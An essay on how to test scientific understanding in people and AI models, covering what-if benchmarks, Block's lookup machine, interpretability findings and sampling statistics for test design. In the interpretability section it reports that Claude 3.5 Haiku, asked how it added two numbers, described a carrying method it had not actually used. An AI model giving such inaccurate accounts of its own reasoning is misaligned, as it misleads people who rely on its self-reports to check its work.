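Barman and colleagues argue against using what-if questions alone, because that would give no credit to an agent that can explain something but can't yet reason about changes to it, and so would hide its progress towards understanding. They add that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but this isn't obvious. The children who worked out which blocks started Gopnik's music machine could say what would happen without a block, but they might have had little to say about why.

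An agent's score depends on how many questions it gets right, with some questions weighted more than others. Barman and colleagues recommend that experts in the field write a varied, representative test and that the examiner run it more than once. They also advise keeping the answers off the internet as far as possible. This matters most for why-questions and what-if questions, because the agent is allowed to look up facts.

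### A test for a five-metre pendulum

Barman and colleagues mention a 5-metre pendulum with a 2-kilogram weight as an example of a specific phenomenon, but don't write a test for it. A short test might look like this.

| Question | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the period of a small swing? | What | About 4.5 seconds |
| Why would a heavier bob make no difference? | Why | Gravity pulls it harder, but it is harder to move in the same proportion |
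| What if the string were four times as long? | What-if, inside the model | About 9 seconds |
| What if the pendulum were on the Moon? | What-if, inside the model | About 11 seconds |
| Would a very wide swing take longer? | What-if, outside the model | Yes, slightly |
| What if the bob's weight stretched the string? | What-if, outside the model | The period would be longer, and a heavier bob would now make a difference |

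The model here is the usual formula for small swings,

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*),

where *T* is the period, *L* the length and *g* the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared on earth. For a 5-metre string this gives 2π√(5/9.81), or about 4.5 seconds. Multiplying the length by four doubles its square root, so the period doubles. On the Moon *g* is only 1.62, and the formula gives about 11 seconds.

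Pointing out that the formula doesn't contain the mass of the bob hardly explains why mass makes no difference. When the string is at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its path with a force of *mg* sin θ. Dividing this force by the mass gives the acceleration, *g* sin θ. A bob twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard, but it also needs twice the force to accelerate at the same rate.

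This explanation also helps with the wide swing, which the formula doesn't cover. The formula is based on a pull that grows in proportion to the angle, but the actual pull grows with the sine of the angle, which increases more slowly. At 60 degrees the pull is only about 83 per cent of the formula's value, so a bob that starts from there takes longer to come back, and the period is about 4.8 seconds.

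The question about the stretching string is the best of the six. If the 2-kilogram bob stretches the string by 10 centimetres, the pendulum becomes 5.1 metres long and each swing takes about 4.53 seconds, up from 4.49. A 4-kilogram bob would stretch the string by 20 centimetres, and each swing would take about 4.57 seconds. Each extra 2 kilograms would mean about eight fewer swings an hour. A student who has memorized "mass doesn't matter" will get the question wrong, while one who knows why it doesn't matter can see that the mass now affects the length.

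The example also shows that "inside" and "outside" depend on the examiner's choice of model. The width of the swing is outside the formula for small swings, but inside the fuller equation, which contains sin θ. A student who has learned that equation could calculate the answer to the question about a wide swing, and for her it would be no more demanding than the question about the Moon.

### Teaching as a test

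Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022, which Barman and colleagues quote and criticize. It is based on the idea that an AI understands something if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. A teacher, human or machine, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions them separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart across various contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding.

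Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands pendulums perfectly would fail if the student were a poor learner, and that a teacher who doesn't understand them might pass. If the teacher thinks that heavy pendulums swing faster and the student believes it, their explanations will be equally bad, and the referee will rate them equally. They also complain that the test is vague about which contexts to use, so different referees could get different results.

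In the revised version, the student takes a test, talks to the teacher, and then takes a second test on the same material with different questions. The rise in the student's score measures how well the teacher passed on understanding. If a student answered two of six pendulum questions correctly immediately before the lesson and five of six comparable ones immediately after, the lesson helped, regardless of what a referee thought of the explanations. A separate test measures the teacher's own understanding.

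The revision deals with the equally bad explanations, because the examiner marks the answers against the facts. It also makes the separate test of the teacher essential, because a good textbook would raise the student's score too, without understanding anything. In practice, the second set of questions might be easier, and a student who starts with five out of six has little room to improve. An examiner could deal with both problems by giving half of a large class the first set before the lesson and the second set after it, giving the other half the sets in the opposite order, and leaving out students who already know the material.

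Barman and colleagues think the test would be most useful when a machine has discovered something that no human understands yet. They suggest that scientists also keep lists of what-if questions whose answers nobody knows. A machine could answer these in advance, and the scientists could mark its answers once experiments had settled the questions.

### From proposal to benchmark

Barman and colleagues ended by calling on scientific communities to write such tests and combine them in a Scientific Understanding Benchmark, under the supervision of independent experts. Three members of the team, including de Regt, took a step towards this with several others in July 2025. In *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), they presented a benchmark framework for fundamental physics with sample questions, and invited physicists to send in more. The benchmark was not yet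 finished, and it covered only one field.

The 2025 version sorts questions by format (multiple-choice questions, mathematical derivations with a single right answer, and programming challenges) instead of by what, why and what-if. Two of the printed samples are why-questions about the Higgs boson. None is a what-if question, though the team still describe understanding as partly a matter of reasoning about different conditions.

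They also propose weighting questions by difficulty. Each question's author rates it from 1 to 5, at least three experts check the rating, and a correct answer earns that many points. They assume that more difficult questions require more understanding. Often they do, but multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head is difficult and takes no more understanding of multiplication than multiplying two small ones. A question that is hard for a physicist because the algebra is long may also be easy for a computer.

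The first results were not very informative. Four leading language models of the time answered the two multiple-choice questions and the two derivations correctly, so these questions didn't distinguish between them. In the programming challenge, six models wrote programs to pick out particle collisions that produce four top quarks. The score is the chance that a program ranks a random collision of this kind above a random one of another kind, so guessing earns 0.5. The models' programs scored between 0.82 and 0.85. Specialized programs by physicists scored 0.84 and 0.85 without extra physics built in, and 0.87 with it. Most of the available marks were therefore for skill at finding patterns in data, and a good programmer who knew little about quarks might have earned them.

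### Who sets the weights and the domain?

Suppose two candidates take the pendulum test. Ana knows only the formula, and she correctly answers the questions about the period, the longer string and the Moon. Ben can't remember the formula, so he can't give those numbers, but he can explain why mass makes no difference and correctly answers the questions about the wide swing and the stretching string. With equal weights, they tie at three out of six. If the two questions from outside the model count double, Ben gets five points out of eight and Ana gets three. If the two from inside it count double instead, Ana gets five and Ben gets three.

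The framework doesn't specify which weights are right. Barman and colleagues leave the choice of questions to experts in each field and say that pass marks will vary with context. Wilkenfeld makes a similar suggestion about accuracy and usefulness, which he treats as separate dimensions of understanding. Usefulness matters most when someone is building a bridge, and accuracy matters more when she is writing a physics textbook. On this view, there may be no single answer to whether Ana or Ben understands pendulums better, and an examiner should say what a score is for before giving it.

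The choice of domain depends on purposes too. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extend what-if questions to technology and argue that the relevant ones depend on a person's role. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. Somebody who looks after a pendulum clock should know that it will run slow in a hot summer because its metal rod expands, but she doesn't need to know about the Moon.

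Others choose the domain by collecting questions people have already asked. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a benchmark for language models built from what-if questions in public sources, including the website xkcd What If, discussion forums and Quora. This method brings in questions a physics examiner would be unlikely to think of, but it favours entertaining ones. Many of the questions also have public answers already, which goes against Barman and colleagues' advice. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, makes a related objection to the usual physics benchmarks, which give a correct answer the same score whether it came from reasoning or from recalling a familiar kind of problem.

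Barman and colleagues intend their framework for both training and testing models, and suggest that developers might prioritize scientific understanding during training. The 2025 team want most of their questions kept private and say that nobody should train a model on them. These positions are compatible because developers can train models on other questions. But if those questions are similar enough to the private ones, a model may learn to answer both without learning much about the subject.

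## Whether understanding is the abilities themselves or the state that produces them

A student who learns to answer every question in a physics benchmark has gained an ability, but whether she has gained any understanding depends partly on how understanding and abilities are related. On one view, which may be called the *ability reading*, understanding consists of the abilities themselves, so a correct answer is a sample of it. On the *state reading*, understanding is something inside the person that produces the abilities, so a correct answer is a symptom of it.

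Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, draws the same contrast for intelligence. A boy who coughs and stays in bed might be faking a cold to get out of school, because a cold is an infection and the coughing is only a sign of it. But if a man has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is faking his fluency to win a scholarship, because speaking Italian like that is what fluency is, rather than a sign of some underlying state he might lack.

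If understanding is the abilities themselves, an examiner can go wrong only by taking too few samples or unrepresentative ones. If it is the state that produces them, something else might produce the same abilities, and asking more questions might not help. But the examiner might then be able to look for the state directly, as a doctor can test for a virus.

Hills leans towards the ability reading but leaves the matter open. Ylikoski and Barman et al. accept that people have mental models but judge those models by what people can do with them. In practice, they treat a test much as the ability reading does.

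### Representations and conscious experience

*Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (Wilkenfeld 2013) combines the two readings by holding that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation has to be mental, so a watchmaker who has lost the use of her hands can still understand watches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the person must be able to alter the representation to draw useful inferences, including correcting small mistakes in it and applying it to similar cases.

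The representation is an inner state, but it counts as understanding only because of what the person could do with it. Even if we could look into a tenant's mind and find a perfect diagram of her heating, we would still need to know what she could do with the diagram to tell whether she understands the heating.

*Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) argues that a person understands if she can use her representation to satisfy the interests that matter in the context, whether or not the representation is accurate. On this account, finding that her representation is false would not show that she lacks understanding.

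Christoph Kelp objects to any account that requires manipulation. He imagines an omniscient being that knows which facts follow from which, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference. Kelp thinks such a being understands everything. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that philosophers who tie understanding to manipulation needn't accept this, since they already doubt that knowing all the facts is enough. It also matters whether the being can't draw inferences or merely doesn't. If it merely doesn't, it has an ability it never uses, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. If it can't, it could still answer any question, but only by consulting an unlimited store of facts, and it is much less obvious that such a being understands anything.

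Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives conscious experience the central role in understanding. In one example, Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits. The news shouldn't have changed her estimate of the risk, but she now grasps a danger she had only believed in before. Similarly, a student may know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasp this much better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed.

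Bourget considers two explanations of the difference. On the inferential theory, grasping a thought depends on its role in reasoning. On the phenomenal theory, which he prefers, it depends on conscious experience. Yet even he accepts that Jane still grasps the danger when she is asleep, and he suggests that this lasting grasp is a disposition to grasp it consciously when she needs to. Nobody else can observe the conscious episodes that manifest this disposition, so Jane's answers to questions could only be indirect evidence of them.

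Large numbers are a good case for Bourget's view. He can use the Sun's volume, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, in a calculation, but he says nothing in his mind would have been different if the numeral had stood for a number ten times as big. He thinks people mostly follow rules for numerals instead of grasping large numbers. It is easy to see that 7 × 100 = 700, but hard to see that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is the same multiplication in binary. If people grasped the numbers themselves, the two should be equally obvious. Someone could therefore do arithmetic perfectly without grasping the numbers.

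Still, Bourget's examples don't separate grasping from ability very cleanly. Jane's new grasp made her quit, and he agrees that grasping generally helps people reason and make decisions. Someone with a real feel for the Sun's size might notice a misprinted exponent that another person would copy. If conscious grasp regularly has such effects, an examiner can test for them. But on Bourget's view, she couldn't detect a test-taker that showed all the effects without having the experience.

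### Strevens on recognizing instances

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also explains understanding in terms of abilities, but requires only one. He holds that understanding why something happens is grasping a correct explanation of it, and that grasping a property in the explanation is being able to recognize its instances. Dog owners grasp what a dog is because they can recognize one, even if they have no theory of what makes an animal a dog. They grasp this better the more reliably they can tell dogs from other things and the more kinds of dog they can recognize.

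One of Strevens's examples is a biology student who wants to pass an exam. Population models often assume that animals mate at random. If they mostly mate with their neighbours, the model underestimates inbreeding, so biologists correct for this by entering a smaller number than the actual population, called the effective population. The student memorises the formulas for this number and when to use each one, and gets the straightforward questions right. Strevens says that she knows a correct explanation but grasps it poorly, because there are infinitely many cases in which she couldn't work out the number. An expert could apply the general idea to any of them.

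Hills's account of grasping includes what a person can do once she has recognized something, whereas Strevens's does not. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can check whether 41 is prime but can do almost nothing else with the idea, yet Strevens thinks she grasps it firmly. The two accounts differ less in science, because a physicist can't recognize an electric charge without knowing something about what charges do.

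Strevens then imagines a case that his account can't handle as it stands. In it, mathematicians define a *thrime* as a prime between 15 and 30. They tell a beginner only that the word stands for some mathematical property, and that the numbers with this property are 17, 19, 23 and 29. She can sort thrimes from other numbers without a mistake, but she has hardly any idea what a thrime is. Strevens therefore adds the condition that whatever enables a person to recognize a property must also be what enables her to think about it. The beginner doesn't meet this condition, because she thinks about thrimes using the word and recognizes them using the list, and the two are almost unrelated.

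This repair is sensible, but anyone who adopts it accepts much of the state reading. The beginner and a mathematician can have the same ability to recognize thrimes and still differ in their grasp, because the ability comes from different things in their heads. An examiner who only showed them numbers couldn't detect the difference. Hills's longer list of abilities distinguishes them better. If the examiner asked which other numbers would be thrimes if the upper limit were 40, the mathematician would say 31 and 37, while the beginner wouldn't know there was a limit.

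### Höhl's answer

Höhl (2024), in *Scientific Understanding*, concludes that scientific understanding is the ability to make sense of a phenomenon. She defines an ability as a disposition to do something successfully by the relevant standards. On her account, people learn abilities by training among others, and can never fully describe how they exercise them.

Her reasons come largely from Gilbert Ryle and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Someone can partly understand chess but can't partly know that today is Monday. People can also understand the same thing in different ways, as Schrödinger and Heisenberg did when they described atoms using different mathematics. People can misunderstand something, but nobody "misknows" it. These are good reasons to deny that understanding is knowledge of a single fact, but weaker reasons to prefer abilities to an inner state, since a mental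 map can also be incomplete, mistaken, or different from someone else's map of the same place.

According to Höhl, scientists exercise this ability in two steps. They first grasp some relation in the phenomenon, which for Höhl means noticing it, and then articulate an explanation. Grimm counts the ability to work out what would change if something were different as part of grasping. Höhl objects that people can't reason about a relation until they are aware of it, so grasping has to come first.

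Her example of someone who took only the first step is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Warming a gas by one degree takes more energy at constant pressure than at constant volume. The kinetic theory implies that the ratio of the two amounts is 1 + 2/*f*, where *f* is the number of independent ways a molecule can move, or its degrees of freedom. A rigid body can travel in three directions and turn about three axes, so *f* is 6 and the ratio is about 1.33. But the measured ratio for air is about 1.4. Maxwell saw that the discrepancy had to do with how molecules move, and he introduced the concept of degrees of freedom, but he never explained the discrepancy. Ludwig Boltzmann did, by treating the molecules as dumbbells. Rotation about a dumbbell's long axis doesn't count, so *f* is 5 and the ratio is 1.4.

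Maxwell was one of the best reasoners in the history of physics but could not solve this problem, so Höhl concludes that reasoning skills alone are not enough for an explanation. A test of Maxwell's general abilities would not have revealed this failure.

Höhl accepts that understanding is an ability, but her answer also seems to make tests indirect evidence of it. By "articulating" an explanation she means constructing it in one's mind, and noticing a relation happens there too. An examiner therefore sees a report of what the ability has produced, not the ability at work. Höhl thinks that anyone who has articulated an explanation can communicate it somehow, and that other people can then check it. She limits this claim to scientists, for whom it is plausible.

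### Hidden abilities

A disposition can be present without showing itself, even when its usual trigger occurs. *Dispositions and Antidotes* (Alexander Bird, 1998) gives the example of a poison, which is still poisonous when an antidote stops it from killing the person who swallowed it. Philosophers call anything that hides a disposition in this way a *mask*.

Fatigue, panic and a question in an unfamiliar language can all mask understanding. Suppose a fire chief understands why a house burned down, then has an operation on his throat and arm that leaves him unable to speak or write for a month. He can't explain the fire to anyone, but it would be absurd to say that he has stopped understanding it. The state reading handles this case easily, because his mental state is still there. On the ability reading, he keeps the ability to explain but temporarily lacks the means to use it. That also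 seems right, but it means that having an ability can't just be giving the right answer whenever anyone asks.

On Strevens's account, grasp is particularly hard to destroy. People keep all of it when they take off their glasses, and even someone who goes blind keeps her grasp of colours, because she still knows how to use a working pair of eyes. Permanent damage to the mind could take that knowledge away. But if nothing outside the mind can destroy grasp, his account is again close to the state reading.

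Changing the test conditions without teaching the candidate anything usually lets an examiner tell whether the candidate has not yet acquired an ability or has it but could not show it. If a candidate fails a written test but then answers similar questions well in conversation, the writing was probably the obstacle.

### Performance without the ability

The opposite of a mask is a *mimic*, which makes an object seem to have a disposition it lacks. In an example from David Lewis, a foam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates foam hears the sound, comes over, and tears the dish to pieces. Someone who saw only that such dishes end up in pieces when struck might conclude that they are fragile.

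Suppose the boy whose house burned down wears a hidden earpiece during a test on the fire, and the fire chief whispers every answer to him. The boy would do well on any question, even a new one, so a longer or more varied test wouldn't expose him. An ability theorist should say that the ability to answer belongs to the chief, but to say so she has to consider where the answers come from.

Strevens excludes this sort of help by requiring recognition to work from end to end without anyone else's assistance. After the war, physics laboratories hired people with no background in physics to look through huge numbers of photographs of particle collisions. Some of these scanners could identify protons very reliably but didn't know how to make the photographs. Strevens compares them to someone who can recognize trilobites only because every specimen has a label. The scanners fall short because they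 need a physicist to make the photographs each time. Having learned the patterns from physicists doesn't count against them, since experts learn from teachers too.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski attribute understanding more broadly, crediting a sociologist and her computer with understanding segregation together. An examiner can accept either view if she decides beforehand who or what she is testing, such as the sociologist alone or the sociologist with her computer. She can then check for outside help, such as answers fed through an earpiece. But this check won't help her if the test-taker has already stored all those answers.

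### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described such a test-taker in 1981 to criticize the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Block imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. They might base the replies on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine only finds its place in this tree of possible conversations and prints the reply stored there.

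Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although no judge could tell it from a person within the hour. Shieber agrees that any intelligence in the replies is Aunt Bertha's. If the judge asks about house fires, the machine will explain faulty wiring and what would have happened with a better fuse just as well as Aunt Bertha would have.

This is a harder case for the ability reading than the earpiece, because nobody helps the machine during the test. Hills holds that an ability's history doesn't matter, but that doesn't settle the case, because Block objects to how the machine produces its answers now. He would object just as much if it had come into existence by chance. An ability theorist can either accept that the machine understands whatever it can talk about for an hour, or require that its answers not come from a list. The second option is more plausible,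 but it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Shieber accepts Block's point that, because such a machine is conceivable, passing a test can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that the machine would be too big for anyone to build. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) summarizes the calculation behind this claim.

Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of things a judge might sensibly have typed. After 20 characters there are about a million possibilities, and after 100 there are about 10³⁰. Shieber takes the universe to have room for at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which a table would exceed after some 400 characters. To be safe, he raises the limit to 10²⁰⁰ bits, which a table would reach after about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a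 minute, the judge would need less than a minute to type or say something for which a machine as big as the universe might have no reply. If the judge does only half the talking, this takes about a minute and a half.

So a machine that could reliably keep up a sensible conversation for longer than that could not be doing it by looking up whole conversations. Shieber later wrote "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", which he introduces in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). To apply the argument to a real machine, a judge also needs a fair sample of conversations, because she has to infer from the ones she has had how the machine would do in all those she might have had.

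The argument is convincing against a complete table, but it depends on the judge being free to say anything. The 729 what-if settings for a house's heating would fit on a few sheets of paper, and a table of thrimes has four entries. A fixed test with 500 questions needs a table of only 500 answers. The narrower the subject and the more predictable the questions, the easier it is to build a small version of Block's machine.

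Ruling out a table also doesn't show that a machine understands. Strevens's biology student has a set of formulas, which cover far more cases than any list of answers she could memorize, and she still has a poor grasp of what she is doing. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument against the Turing Test might succeed.

### Looking inside

If a mimic can give the same answers as someone who understands, a natural next step is to examine how each arrives at them. This is very difficult with a person, but researchers can read and change every number in an artificial neural network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from those numbers how a network does what it does.

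*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early success with a small network that added numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 112 + 5 made 4. The researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). At first it got those right and did badly on the rest, much as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got almost all the others right as well.

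The researchers found that the network was treating numbers as angles, like positions of the hour hand, and combining them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the cosine of the sum, and the matching formula for sines gives 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock, five hours after nine. The network then gives the highest score to the answer with the closest angle. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the network uses several circles at once and spaces the numbers differently around each, so that a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is far from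 it on another.

Somebody who knows how the network adds can predict how it will answer sums it has never been given. A list of correct answers supports such a prediction much less, since a lookup table might have produced them. The researchers also found that the adding mechanism was forming while the network still did badly on new sums. Memorized answers were obscuring its effect, and the score rose sharply as further training removed them. The network therefore had a masked ability, which a test of its answers alone would have missed.

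Inspecting the network wasn't necessary here, because a computer can quickly check all 12,769 sums. Inspection would be more useful for a domain too large to check. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't settle whether the network understands addition. With this mechanism, the network can't add on a clock with 60 hours, which someone who understood the original sums could presumably do. Hills would count that against the network regardless of how it computes the original sums.

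*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. It has understanding of the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a mechanism that connects them, as the network did with addition.

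They also warn that a language model often has several mechanisms working in parallel, some principled and others little more than rules of thumb. Finding a principled mechanism therefore doesn't show that it produced a particular answer or will produce the next one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Newman would want candidates to show their working, but an examiner who gave marks for this working would have rewarded a correct explanation of a method the model hadn't used.

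### How far inspection depends on behaviour

Inspection is still very incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they studied a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which could leave out something that mattered. To tell whether a model understands pendulums, an examiner would need to know about much more than a few prompts.

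Inspectors also have to interpret what they find, because the numbers inside a network aren't labelled "angle" or "ends in 5". Nanda and colleagues supported their interpretation partly by removing components of the network. When they removed the ones that corresponded to the important circles, its answers went wrong, but removing the others made them no worse. Lindsey and colleagues likewise altered parts of the model to see whether its output changed as they predicted. Ylikoski could fairly point out that both teams were using outward performance to judge a claim about what was inside.

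Inspection still differs from an ordinary test because researchers can change the mechanism as well as the question, and see which answers depend on it. Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table, and a network that adds angles might give the same answer to every sum, but damage would affect them differently. Deleting one entry from the table would spoil one sum, while deleting one of the circles the network uses to represent numbers would affect many.

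Researchers might learn which mechanisms go with good answers across a wide range of questions, and then look for those mechanisms in a model that has answered only a few. Similarly, doctors had to study sick people to discover which viruses cause which diseases, but a laboratory can now find a virus in someone who has no symptoms yet. Researchers would still have to decide which answers count as good, so disagreements between Hills, Strevens and de Regt about which abilities matter would also affect which mechanisms researchers choose.

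None of this helps much with a human candidate. No brain scan can show whether Ana or Ben has the better idea of how a pendulum works, so even an examiner who believes that understanding is an inner state has to infer it from a limited number of answers.

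## What a finite set of questions can establish about an open-ended ability

No finite list of correct answers proves that someone can answer every question in an unlimited domain. A student could answer a million questions about pendulums correctly and get the next one wrong. The same is true of dispositions in general. Watching ten spoonfuls of salt dissolve doesn't prove that the eleventh will, yet chemists routinely measure solubility, and the practice is considered reasonable.

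Chemists and glassmakers draw general claims from a few trials by relying on something besides the trials. A chemist knows that one spoonful of pure salt is much like another. A glassmaker can't assume her glasses are all alike, since some may have cooled too fast, but she can pick a few at random from a batch and break them. An examiner can likewise pick questions at random. Or she can rely on what she knows about the mistakes people make, as the chemist relies on what she knows about salt, and may then need very few questions. For now, we can assume that nobody has prepared for her particular test.

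### Picking questions at random

Suppose a candidate would get a proportion *p* of the questions in some domain wrong. If the examiner picks one at random, the chance of a correct answer is 1 − *p*. If she picks *n* questions independently, the chance that every answer is correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A long run of correct answers is therefore unlikely unless *p* is small. To turn this into a limit, the examiner can look for the error rate that would produce a perfect score only 5 per cent of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

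*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a candidate answers 300 random questions without a mistake, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the candidate's error rate is below about 1 per cent. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication should bear in mind that the risk might still be as high as 1 in 100. They state the rule for more than 30 cases, and with fewer the limit it gives is too high. For six questions it gives 50 per cent, but the exact limit is 39 per cent. Even then, someone with a perfect score on a test as short as the one for the five-metre pendulum could still get many other such questions wrong.

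The size of the domain doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred random questions give the same limit for the 729 settings of the heating map as for the 3.5 billion settings of a map with 20 variables. So the number of questions an ability covers, even if it is far more than anyone can ask, is not alone a serious obstacle to measuring it.

Small errors take many questions to find. The tenant who thinks that warm air rises through the ducts by itself is wrong about 27 of the 729 settings. She has a 47 per cent chance of answering 20 random questions correctly, and the examiner would need to ask about 80 to reduce this to 5 per cent.

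The figure of 95 per cent means that someone with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get a perfect score at most about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that someone with a perfect score has a 95 per cent chance of having an error rate below 1 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people take the test of 300 questions, of whom 10 never make a mistake and 990 get 1 per cent of questions wrong on average. About 49 of the 990 will get a perfect score by chance, so only 10 of about 59 perfect scores, or 17 per cent, will belong to people who never make mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including prior information, such as how common each error rate is, in the calculation. It warns that an upper limit of this kind looks cautious but can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

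### Where open-endedness causes trouble

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule of 3/*n* requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. An examiner therefore needs a defined domain of questions, random and independent selection from it, and a reliable grader. The questions don't have to be equally hard. If a candidate always fails questions that involve power cuts and never fails any others, her chance of failing a randomly chosen question is always the proportion of questions that involve power cuts.

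A defined domain is the hardest of these to supply. Hills doesn't say how similar the new cases must be, and nobody can list every question about a house's heating once open windows and birds' nests count. Without such a list, an examiner can't pick questions at random. She usually writes questions that seem to her varied and representative, as Barman and colleagues advise. This is sensible, but her questions are not a random sample of those she might have written, so the limit of 3/*n* doesn't strictly apply.

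The whole numbers are a clearly defined domain, but because there are infinitely many of them, it is impossible to pick one at random so that each has the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the chances of enough numbers would add up to more than 1, and if it were zero, the chances of all the numbers would add up to zero. An examiner therefore has to give some numbers more weight than others, and a pupil has no error rate across the whole domain until those weights are chosen. Suppose a pupil can double any number of up to six digits but always fails with longer ones. If the examiner first picks a length between one and ten digits, and then a number of that length, the pupil gets 40 per cent wrong. If the examiner picks evenly from all the numbers below ten billion, the same pupil gets 99.99 per cent wrong.

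Questions may also not be independent. If the examiner invents ten houses and asks 30 questions about fires in each, a candidate who is comfortable with those ten houses may get all 300 right. Her score may be little better as evidence about other houses than a perfect score on ten questions, for which the limit is 26 per cent.

There is some evidence that a domain can easily shift without anyone noticing. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition programs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new photographs following the original method, and the programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss whether researchers had gradually fitted their programs to the old photographs. If they had, the loss should not have been smaller for newer programs, but it was. Recht and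 colleagues attributed the loss to subtle differences in how they had collected the photographs. The ranking of the programs hardly changed, though. An examiner who only wants to know which of two candidates is better can therefore be less exact about the domain than one who wants to know how good they are.

A careless grader undermines the limit in another way. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, a perfect score on 300 questions shows only that the error rate is below 2 per cent, and asking more questions doesn't make the grader more careful. Open-ended abilities also make this problem worse, because a computer can check whether somebody has doubled a number correctly, but a judge has to assess an explanation of a fire in the candidate's own words.

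### The test as a sample

Educational measurement has long treated tests as samples. Reliability had meant roughly the agreement between equivalent tests, but in the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues reinterpreted it as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of possible observations. They required random sampling, but the observations did not need to be equivalent. This suits an ability like explaining a fire, which can involve performances as different as talking to an insurer and drawing a circuit for an apprentice.

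*Generalizability theory* splits the variation in scores by source. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* introduces it with an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. She has to decide which observations she would accept, for example which essay topics and which markers, and then which of them she wants to generalize over when she makes a decision about someone. A pupil's score may be high because the pupil writes well, because the topic suited her, or because the marker likes her style.

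Suppose a study of some pupils' essays finds that real differences between the pupils have a variance (a measure of spread) of 4. The match between pupil and topic adds 6, the match between pupil and marker adds 1, and everything else adds 4. With *t* topics and *m* markers, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences is

G = 4 / (4 + 6/*t* + 1/*m* + 4/*tm*).

| Topics | Markers | G |
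|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.81 |

With a single marker, G cannot exceed 0.80, because the marker's preferences affect every essay. Ten topics and four markers give a higher G than any number of topics with one marker. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others. If the grading model favours some systems over others, adding graders helps but adding questions does not.

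These calculations can also show that an average hides large differences between benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to language models on four safety benchmarks, with four versions of the software through which the models worked. About 59 per cent of the variation came from the match between model and benchmark, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another. G was only 0.25, and would have risen to about 0.51 with eight versions of the software and twelve benchmarks. The estimate is very rough because the analysis included only five models (the 95 per cent interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88), but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a few benchmarks as a sample of one general ability.

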